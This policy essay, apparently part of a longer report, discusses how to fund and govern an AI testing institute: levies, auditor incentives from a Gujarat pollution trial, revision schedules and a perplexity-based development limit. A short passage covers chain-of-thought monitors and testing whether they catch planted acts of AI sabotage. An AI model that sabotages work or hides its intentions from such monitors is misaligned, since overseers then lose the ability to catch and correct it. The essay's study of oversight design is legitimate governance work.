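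Politicians can also interfere. In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director told CAISI to stop its reports, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was among those asking for more money and support for the centre.

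Membership dues work for FINRA, which brokers have to join, but a member of a voluntary body such as SAFA could stop paying after a bad result.

**Philanthropic** funding can start quickly and pay for work that no company wants done. Brundage and colleagues want donors, companies and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the auditors are. But grants end, and donors have their own views about AI and may own shares in a developer. A foundation also can't make an unwilling company take part. Donations are better suited to founding or monitoring an institute than to supporting it for decades.

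**Fees per test** bring in more money as the work increases, so the institute doesn't need to guess its budget years ahead. Euro NCAP and NIST's validation programme for cryptographic modules both use them. Fees are risky when the company under test also chooses the tester. A large experiment with pollution auditors in India showed how serious this problem can be and how to reduce it.

### The Gujarat trial

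Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, though the state recertified auditors every two years and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 to the new system, leaving 240 under the old one, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *New approach to emissions auditing*. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

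- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than an honest audit of a typical factory cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The less accurate half got 35,000 or 40,000 rupees per audit, and the more accurate half got 52,500.

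Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 per cent of pollution readings were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56 per cent were. False reports of compliance made up the difference of 29 percentage points. Many auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit. For one common air pollutant, they reported that 73 per cent of factories were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found 19 per cent in that range.

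The new system cut the gap by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

Emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the fall came from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, which gave other factories less reason to clean up. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

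The trial tested the four reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers didn't assign it separately from the other reforms. They argue that the reforms support one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

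#### What an AI institute could copy

The central fund is the easiest part to copy. Developers would pay into it, and the institute would pay testers a fee that covered the cost of their work.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester, but only if there were enough testers. It would achieve little if only two firms in the world could run a trial on biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as a tester of frontier models would. The institute could reasonably assign each tester to a developer for three years.

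AI models are in one way easier to retest than factory emissions, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model, while emissions change from day to day. Repeating an automated benchmark is cheap, but repeating Heron's trial with 120 novices would cost as much as the original, so the institute might instead have a second team reanalyse the raw results.

The institute should not copy Gujarat's practice of paying pollution auditors for accuracy, at least for red teaming. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest red teams may get very different results because one is more skilled. If the institute paid teams for agreeing with each other, it could punish a team that found a new way around the safeguards.

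The trial also suggests a weakness in voluntary testing. Factories cleaned up when they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. If nobody can act on an honest report about Heron, its developer may have little reason to change anything.

### A compulsory levy

A levy leaves the payer less choice than a fee does. The American accounting system has two levies, one that funds the PCAOB and one that funds the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes accounting rules. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that issue securities must pay both.

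The PCAOB drafts a budget, and the SEC comments on it and must approve the final version. The levy may not exceed the expenses the law allows the PCAOB to recover. For 2026 it is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers the rest. The law divides the companies' share by market value, so a company with 0.1 per cent of the total value would pay about $280,000. The SEC also reviews FASB's levy each year, and found the 2026 fee fair and reasonable, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026).

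The PCAOB inspects audit firms but collects its levy from the companies whose accounts need auditing, so an audit firm can't threaten the PCAOB's income. A levy on AI developers would lack this advantage, because the developers under test would be the ones paying. It would still be safer than a fee, since a developer would owe the same amount whether its model passed or failed.

The PCAOB's recent history shows how a levy can go wrong. Ho reports that one of its board members complained that the budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, although the body regularly spent less than it planned. The SEC then approved cuts of 9.4 per cent to the budget and 18.4 per cent to the levy for 2026. Atkins said the levy "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He had a point, since the companies that pay it can't take their business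 elsewhere if the money is wasted. But an overseer with the power to cut a wasteful budget can also use it to underfund a body whose work it dislikes.

A levy isn't entirely exempt from the government's budget rules either. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) notes that automatic federal spending cuts apply to the PCAOB, which must hold back 5.7 per cent of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, until the following year.

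#### What 0.1 per cent would raise

A small levy on the leading developers could pay for a large institute. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

| Source of money | Amount a year |
| --- | --- |
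| 0.1% of OpenAI's reported revenue | $70 million |
| 0.1% of Anthropic's reported revenue | $65 million |
| Both together | $135 million |
| AISI's current budget | About $86 million |
| CAISSI's current budget | $10–15 million |

The levy would raise more than both government institutes spend. A customer paying $200 a month for an AI service would pay 20 cents more if the developer passed on the whole cost.

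These revenue figures are unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a full year and so overstate what a fast-growing company has actually earned. Reports in mid-August had put OpenAI's figure at a little over $40 billion. With that number, the levy would raise about $105 million, still slightly more than the two budgets combined.

Revenue has other faults as a basis for the levy. Google earns money from its models partly through search and other products, so it could dispute for years how much of that revenue counts. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn very little from a model that needs extensive testing. A flat charge for every frontier developer, plus a share based on the previous year's audited revenue, would solve some of these problems.

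Approving a budget first and then dividing the bill among developers, as the PCAOB does, would also be better than giving the institute a fixed percentage of developers' sales. With a fixed percentage, the institute's income would rise with those sales, including sales of models it had just passed.

Only a legislature can impose a levy. SAFA's founders could agree to pay similar amounts by contract, but they couldn't make Meta or a new rival contribute.

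### Separating the rule-writer, the auditor and the auditor's overseer

FASB writes the accounting rules, private firms check whether companies follow them, and the PCAOB checks the firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar separation for AI. Private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would examine developers, using deep access to their confidential information. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would write standards for how to audit, accredit the auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could pay its staff more than a government agency does.

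To make capture harder, the institute's board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Its money would come from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members. Sharing that power might have protected CAISI's director, but the White House would be unlikely to give other governments a say over a body that tests American models.

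The paper also proposes four levels of assurance to show how thorough an audit was. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, which isn't yet technically possible. Many of the paper's authors would gain from such a system, because they work for organisations that test AI or hope to audit it, including METR and Apollo Research. To their credit, they also want progress by the end of 2026 towards replacing the practice of developers paying their own auditors. They don't recommend a particular replacement, but they see promise in payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. However, an insurer only has to pay up to the policy limit, and the damage from a pandemic would exceed that.

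The proposed overseer resembles the PCAOB more than FASB. It would decide how auditors should work, but the paper leaves open who should decide how dangerous a model may be. The paper mentions a proposal for governments to set the acceptable level of risk. A benchmarking institute would have to write the rules, as FASB does, and should leave inspecting auditors to another body. A body that did both would have a reason to blame auditors for failures caused by its own badly designed tests.

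Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They propose keeping the goals stable and letting the methods change. A rule could permanently forbid a model from giving novices substantial help with a biological weapon, while the institute replaced the benchmark, the trial and the list of attacks as often as needed. The institute would need permanent staff who could rewrite a test in weeks, and a budget that let them do so without waiting for a legislature each time.

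## How developers can rely on standards that change

Developers may work on a model for months before an outside tester sees it. They can plan that work only if they know roughly what the tests will require, so any revision to the standards can upset their plans.

Developers also lack certainty when no standard is published, because they can't prepare to meet unspecified criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal minimum standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified.

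### Rules and open standards

In 1992 Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. If the law only forbids driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards what was excessive. Kaplow called this second kind of provision a standard, but a published safety standard can contain both kinds, so "open standard" is a clearer name.

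A rule takes a lot of work to write because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the definition of which incidents count was still not settled. With an open standard, the effort comes when people use it, because everyone has to guess what a court will decide. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the effort when many people do much the same thing, and open standards are worth it when cases are rare and varied.

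Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which by that reasoning favors open standards. But for the worst hazards, a rule is worth writing even if it covers only a few models, because a court can't do much good after a model has helped someone start a pandemic, and no developer could pay for the damage.

A rule such as "score below X on test Y" favours a new company with few lawyers, which can run the test and know whether it complies. It also favours a developer that trains its model to pass the test and neglects everything else. A developer with an unusual design may suffer, because its model may be safe for a reason the test can't detect.

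"Use state-of-the-art safeguards" is an open standard. Large developers can cope with it more easily, since they help define the state of the art and can pay lawyers to argue over whatever is unclear. It also lets any developer that finds a better method use it without waiting for the institute to rewrite a test. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared standards that suit different technical approaches, and they concede that applying them will take some judgement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). When a standard allows for more designs, developers are less sure in advance whether they will be judged to meet it.

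Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, relies almost entirely on open standards. Developers would have to publish their approach to safety, and courts would apply ordinary liability law to any harm. For three years, states couldn't pass certain kinds of AI law. This approach avoids setting fixed rules while people still know little about the technology. It works best for harms that courts see often and companies can afford to compensate, such as losses from bad financial advice.

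### How often to revise

A simple model illustrates the cost of revising too often or too rarely. Suppose each revision costs K, which includes the developers' cost of adapting to it. Suppose also that the cost of an outdated standard grows by *a* per month for each month of its age. If the institute revises every T months, the average monthly cost is:

K/T + aT/2

The first term, K/T, is the cost of a revision spread over T months. The second, aT/2, is the average cost of the standard's age, since that cost rises steadily from zero after one revision to aT just before the next. A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their total is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2K/a).

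With *K* = 18 and *a* = 1, the best interval is √36, or 6 months. If models improve faster and *a* is 4, the best interval is √9, or 3 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for AI.

| Months between revisions | Monthly cost when a = 1 | Monthly cost when a = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 25.5 |
| 36 | 18.5 | 72.5 |

A standard that ages four times as fast needs revision only twice as often. An institute doesn't have to find the exact best interval between revisions, because one that is twice or half as long adds only 25 per cent to the cost. A much larger error adds far more. When *a* is 4, a three-year cycle costs six times as much as a three-month one.

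If the institute gives developers *L* months' notice of a finished standard, the standard is already *L* months old when it takes effect, which adds *aL* to the monthly cost. For example, two months' notice adds 8 when *a* is 4. The best interval between revisions doesn't depend on *L*, so an institute can decide separately how often to revise and how much notice to give.

The model leaves out a good deal:

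- Standards often go out of date suddenly, for example when someone finds a new attack, and one catastrophe could outweigh years of revision costs.
- K varies. Replacing some leaked questions costs much less than changing a threshold, so an institute could do the first every month and the second once a year.
- Frequent revisions make scores harder to compare, and a new version can be worse than the old one.
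- Developers pay much of K, while the public bears most of the cost of an old standard. A body that developers control would therefore tend to choose too long an interval.

### Which version applies to a model

Suppose a developer starts training Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, on 1 January. Version 1 of the institute's standard, then in force, allows a release if outside testers get past the safeguards in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. On 1 May the institute publishes version 2, which lowers the limit to 1 in 500 starting on 1 August. The developer submits Heron for testing on 15 July and wants to release it on 1 September. Testers get past its safeguards in 6 of 1,000 attempts, so Heron meets version 1 but not version 2.

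| When the version is fixed | What Heron must meet | Can it go on sale on 1 September? | What a developer could exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | Version 1 | Yes | Start a small training run early, then keep adding to it for years |
| Submission for testing | Version 1 | Yes | Submit an unfinished model in late July |
| Release | Version 2 | Not until its safeguards improve | Hurry the release into July, or use the model in-house without releasing it |

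Fixing the version of the standard at the start of training protects the developer's largest investment, but outsiders often can't tell when training started. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. If an earlier start date let a developer meet an easier standard, the institute would need a register of training runs and a definition of a new run.

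Setting the applicable version of the standard at release gives the public the most up-to-date protection. However, Heron's developer might learn of a change after the tests were finished, and a rival could lobby for a change at that point.

Submission is probably the best compromise if the institute adds two conditions. The result should apply only to the exact model submitted, and it should expire if the developer doesn't release that model within, say, 90 days. Developers would then gain little by submitting an unfinished model to stay under version 1.

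The institute could also update different parts of the standard on different schedules for models already submitted. A developer can replace a filter in days, but may need months to retrain a model. The institute could therefore hold each model to the training requirements in force when it was submitted, and apply the newest requirements for filters and account monitoring to every model on sale. Heron would then have to meet the 1 in 500 limit by 1 August, or by the end of a short transition period, and its developer could probably do so without retraining it.

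A model needs checks before release, while it is still in-house. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments when a new frontier model starts training, when its developer begins using it internally, and when it is released, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Each assessment could use the version of the standard in force on that day. A developer would then know the requirements for the next stage, though not for the whole life of the model.

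American law offers some protection against late changes if a federal agency writes the standard. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that an agency can't make a rule retroactive unless Congress has clearly allowed it. In 2012 the court threw out decisions against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity after the programmes had aired. Neither ruling would help Heron's developer much, since a rule about releases after 1 August isn't retroactive just because training began in January.

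### Ways to combine change with reliance

ARI's blueprint keeps developers' duties stable but lets the tests change. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework covering five dangers set in law by Congress: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. A regulator could add dangers to this list but not remove any. Under these duties, the regulator would set minimum standards and update them on a fixed cycle, whose length the blueprint doesn't specify.

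Under this plan, the developer of Heron could count on having to test for biological risk for years to come, even if it couldn't know what next year's test would be. The plan also separates two questions that a developer would otherwise have to answer together. Examiners would check whether the developer follows its own framework, and the government would judge whether the framework meets the current minimum.

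#### Timetables and transition periods

As Khan explains, a federal agency that wants to change binding requirements normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for each change. This slows revision, but it lets companies plan and makes it harder for one of them to influence the outcome unnoticed. A new rule also usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

That is a minimum, and the right transition period depends on what a developer has to change. Thirty days might be enough to add a new filter, while a requirement that affects training could need six months. Euro NCAP can publish its plans years ahead, and NIST can retire cryptographic algorithms in stages, because their standards go out of date more slowly than those for frontier AI.

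#### Grandfathering

A model that passed version 1 of a standard could stay on sale for a limited time after version 2 takes effect, perhaps a year, and then have to pass the current version. Without an expiry date, developers would have a reason to keep old models on sale for as long as possible. The grace period shouldn't cover a model whose safeguards attackers have learned to bypass, because that model is now more dangerous than when it passed.

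#### Safe harbours

Under ARI's blueprint, passing an examination would never protect a developer from lawsuits. Mynavi News reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with AI regulation. California dropped its proposed defence against lawsuits. Developers are therefore unlikely to get broad protection soon.

A narrower safe harbour would be easier to defend. If a developer met the version of the standard then in force and reported its results honestly, the regulator couldn't fine it for failing a later version. Injured people could still sue. ARI's plan includes similar protections for reports on automated research. It would never penalise a truthful disclosure by itself, and it would protect a developer that corrected its filing errors in good faith.

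#### Advance rulings and deadlines

A US taxpayer can sometimes get a letter from the tax authority explaining how it will apply the law to a planned transaction. The taxpayer can generally rely on the letter if they described the transaction accurately and completely. An AI regulator could do the same for a developer that wanted to know whether a new monitoring method counted as state of the art. It should publish its answers, without names or trade secrets, so that smaller companies can use them too.

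A developer also needs to know what happens if the regulator is late. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require federal testing before release, but a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. The testers couldn't block a release in any case. Khan notes that the testing requirement would bind only as far as the testing centre had the staff to keep up. ARI would instead halt further development or deployment when there was a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, until the dispute was resolved. OpenAI's plan gives developers a date they can rely on, but also a reason to hope that the testers stay underfunded. ARI's would let a slow regulator hold up a safe model for months. A sensible compromise would allow release after a missed deadline for milder hazards, but require a decision for the worst ones.

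#### Emergency orders and appeals

No timetable can cover every danger, so ARI would let senior officials order an immediate halt to training, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal.

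A developer couldn't predict such an emergency order, but it would know how long one could last without the government going to court. The time limits also make it harder for officials to use these orders routinely to change the standard.

Ordinary test results need a quicker appeal process. If Heron fails, its developer might believe the testers used the wrong version or the scoring program had a fault. A small technical panel could check this in a week or two. If the questions are secret, the panel could examine them itself and report only whether the complaint was right.

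#### State law

Even a stable federal standard wouldn't cover everything a developer had to do. Under ARI's blueprint, states could still demand more, and federal compliance would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, which would give developers a single set of rules. But Khan warns that if Congress overrides state law before the federal tests exist, there may be a period with no working rules.

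### Referring to a private body's current standard

A law that names version 2 of an outside standard stays with version 2 until lawmakers change it. With a dynamic reference, the law applies whichever version is current, so a revision becomes binding without another vote. This is the fastest way to update a legal requirement, but it lets the body that writes the standard change people's duties without the approval of anyone they elected.

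In 1996 Pennsylvania's legislature required doctors in workers' compensation cases to rate injured workers using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. The guide was then in its fourth edition. A doctor later used the sixth to rate Mary Ann Protz, a school district employee with an injured knee, as 10 per cent impaired. A rating below 50 per cent moved a worker to partial disability benefits, which ended after 500 weeks. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck the provision down because the legislature had given the association the power to decide what the law required. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming a particular printing of the sixth edition and lowering the cut-off to 35 per cent.

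When a federal regulation refers to an outside publication, the reference covers only the approved edition, so the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer edition.

Congress can involve private bodies in making rules, but the Supreme Court has set limits. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935) it struck down a law that let trade groups draft codes of conduct for the president to make binding. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) it rejected a law under which most of the coal industry could set wages and hours for the rest. The court objected especially to giving this power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. A law that required every rival developer to follow the standards of a developer-run body such as SAFA would raise the same objection.

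In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the court accepted a revised coal law because industry boards now only proposed prices and a government commission decided on them. It reasoned similarly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). There, a private company calculates figures that determine how much telephone companies pay into a subsidy fund, and the FCC can reject or change them. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures count as approved.

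This suggests that government approval needn't take long. An AI institute could send each new version of its standards to an agency, which would have a few weeks to reject or change it. But the company's figures are mostly estimates made under detailed FCC rules, while setting a pass mark for biological risk takes much more judgement, so a court might want evidence that the agency had actually considered the pass mark.

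The agency also has to be able to reject a standard because it is bad policy. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission could check only whether the rules were consistent with the law, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that this wasn't enough. Within weeks Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the new arrangement for writing rules but still objected to the private authority's enforcement powers. Two other appeals courts upheld those powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the courts to reconsider these cases.

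ARI's blueprint largely avoids the problem because a government regulator would write the standards. Private verifiers could contribute information but would have no power to make or interpret the rules. Congress would still have to give the regulator enough guidance to satisfy the courts, and the list of five dangers would help.

### What should trigger a revision

Revisions triggered by a fixed date are the easiest for developers to plan around. A fixed date also stops an institute from putting off a difficult revision indefinitely. But if the institute reviews its tests every June and a model saturates them in July, the next review is 11 months away.

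An incident is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it often comes after people have been hurt. It can also draw too much attention to the last failure. The breach at Hugging Face was a good reason to improve how models are contained during testing, but it revealed very little about biological risk.

Capability can be a clearer trigger for revision. An institute could promise to replace a benchmark once any model scored above 80 per cent, and developers could watch scores approach that level. But a developer knows how its unreleased model performs long before anyone else does. ARI would require each developer to report quarterly on how far it had automated its own research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. It singles out automated research because this could speed up progress in every other area and make standards outdated before their next scheduled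 revision.

New research may matter to a standard even when no new model has appeared. Researchers might discover that models recognise a particular test, or that novices who succeed in a simulated laboratory usually fail in a real one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argued for issuing rough rules early and revising them continually, because mature research on AI risk could easily take decades. He advised critics to worry less about how rigorous companies' early frameworks are, and to look at how often companies revise them and whether they list and eventually resolve the main open questions.

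Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and his advice would have helped companies with weak frameworks. The list of questions is still a good idea for an institute. If the biology standard stated that nobody yet knew how well the simulation predicted real success, developers would know where the next change was likely to come from, and an answer would trigger a review.

These triggers work best together. The institute could review its standards every six months, or sooner if a model saturated a test, an incident exposed a gap, or outside experts confirmed that a test was measuring the wrong thing.

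### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit to common limits on how powerful their models may become. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The industry standard would specify the first limit and the milestones for passing it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

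The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log *pᵢ*

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

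The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the scores OpenAI disclosed for unseen parts of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that solved the problems.

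A major advantage of such a limit is that a developer could estimate, before an expensive training run, whether a model would exceed it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final score on the company's internal code from much smaller models, trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Developers can't reliably predict results this way for a test of biological uplift.

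Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit.

#### Objections to the measure

Perplexity is a poor measure of abilities that a model gains after its main training run. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and could do far more. Most of that progress came from later training and reasoning, according to thezvi. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have prevented almost none of that progress. A developer could stop its main training run just before reaching such a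 limit and spend the rest of its money on other methods.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different training data, test data and ways of dividing text into tokens. Microsoft's AI chief has said that the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's private code couldn't serve as a common test, since a rival's model that had never seen OpenAI's way of writing software would probably score below its real ability. A shared set of texts would solve this only if it stayed out of everyone's training data.

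No one knows how low the score can go, either. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make mistakes. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki warning that smaller gains will bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the lowest possible score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.72 might therefore be safely above the score at which the next dangerous ability appears, or already below it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artefact of how the company measured the scores. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using little test data.

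These objections rule out using perplexity as the only measure, which Pachocki didn't propose, but it could still serve as an early warning. A model predicted to cross a certain score would need a full set of dangerous-capability tests, and the results would determine what happened next.

#### Objections to the milestone

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's statement of 30 November added that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor a model. Someone would still have to decide when a successor was good enough. The institute could, for instance, require a monitor to catch 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers had planted, while wrongly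 flagging fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless actions. Without a number like this, a developer waiting at the limit would have a strong reason to declare the problem solved. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's pause, which lasts until Anthropic itself is satisfied.

Milestones also make planning difficult because nobody can schedule a scientific discovery. The first one might take three months or ten years. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed to Congress is easier to plan around, although some uncertainty remains because an agency could extend it. Ninety days may also pass without anyone learning enough to make the next step safe. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait on its own models.

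A fixed waiting period and an evidence requirement could work together. At the end of the period, the agency could extend it only by naming the evidence that was still missing. A developer would then know what it had to show, even if it didn't know how long that would take.

The Vanguard USA reported in November that OpenAI had proposed a limit that no other developer had yet publicly accepted. A company that followed the limit on its own would have no assurance that its rivals were waiting too.

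### Loosening a standard

Standards may also turn out to be too strict. A test may overestimate a danger, or a new safeguard may make an older one unnecessary. Keeping a useless requirement costs money, takes testers away from more important work, and can give developers a reason to distrust the rest of the standard. Altman expects limits on AI to relax as confidence in safety measures grows and people's abilities increase, according to NDTV Profit.

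Under ARI, the regulator could relax technical requirements but could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. Suppose a standard requires two filters on Heron's answers, which together let through 1 in 500 dangerous requests. If a single new filter lets through only 1 in 1,000, the regulator could drop the requirement for two. It couldn't raise the permitted failure rate to 1 in 100 just because developers found 1 in 500 too expensive to meet.

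This would prevent the quiet weakening seen in several companies' frameworks. But it works only when people can measure the margin of safety, and for many AI risks they can't. It also leaves no obvious way to correct a margin that was too strict from the start. If research showed that the simulated laboratory was far easier than real work with a pathogen, a developer could argue that allowing a higher score was now just as safe, while a critic could argue that any increase in the allowed score reduced the margin.

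A regulator that can never undo a mistake also has a reason to set its first standard too low. It could avoid this by marking early thresholds as provisional and setting a date by which it must confirm or change each one. Until then, it could loosen a threshold if it published new evidence that the original was wrong and let independent experts examine that evidence, but not merely because a developer complained about cost.
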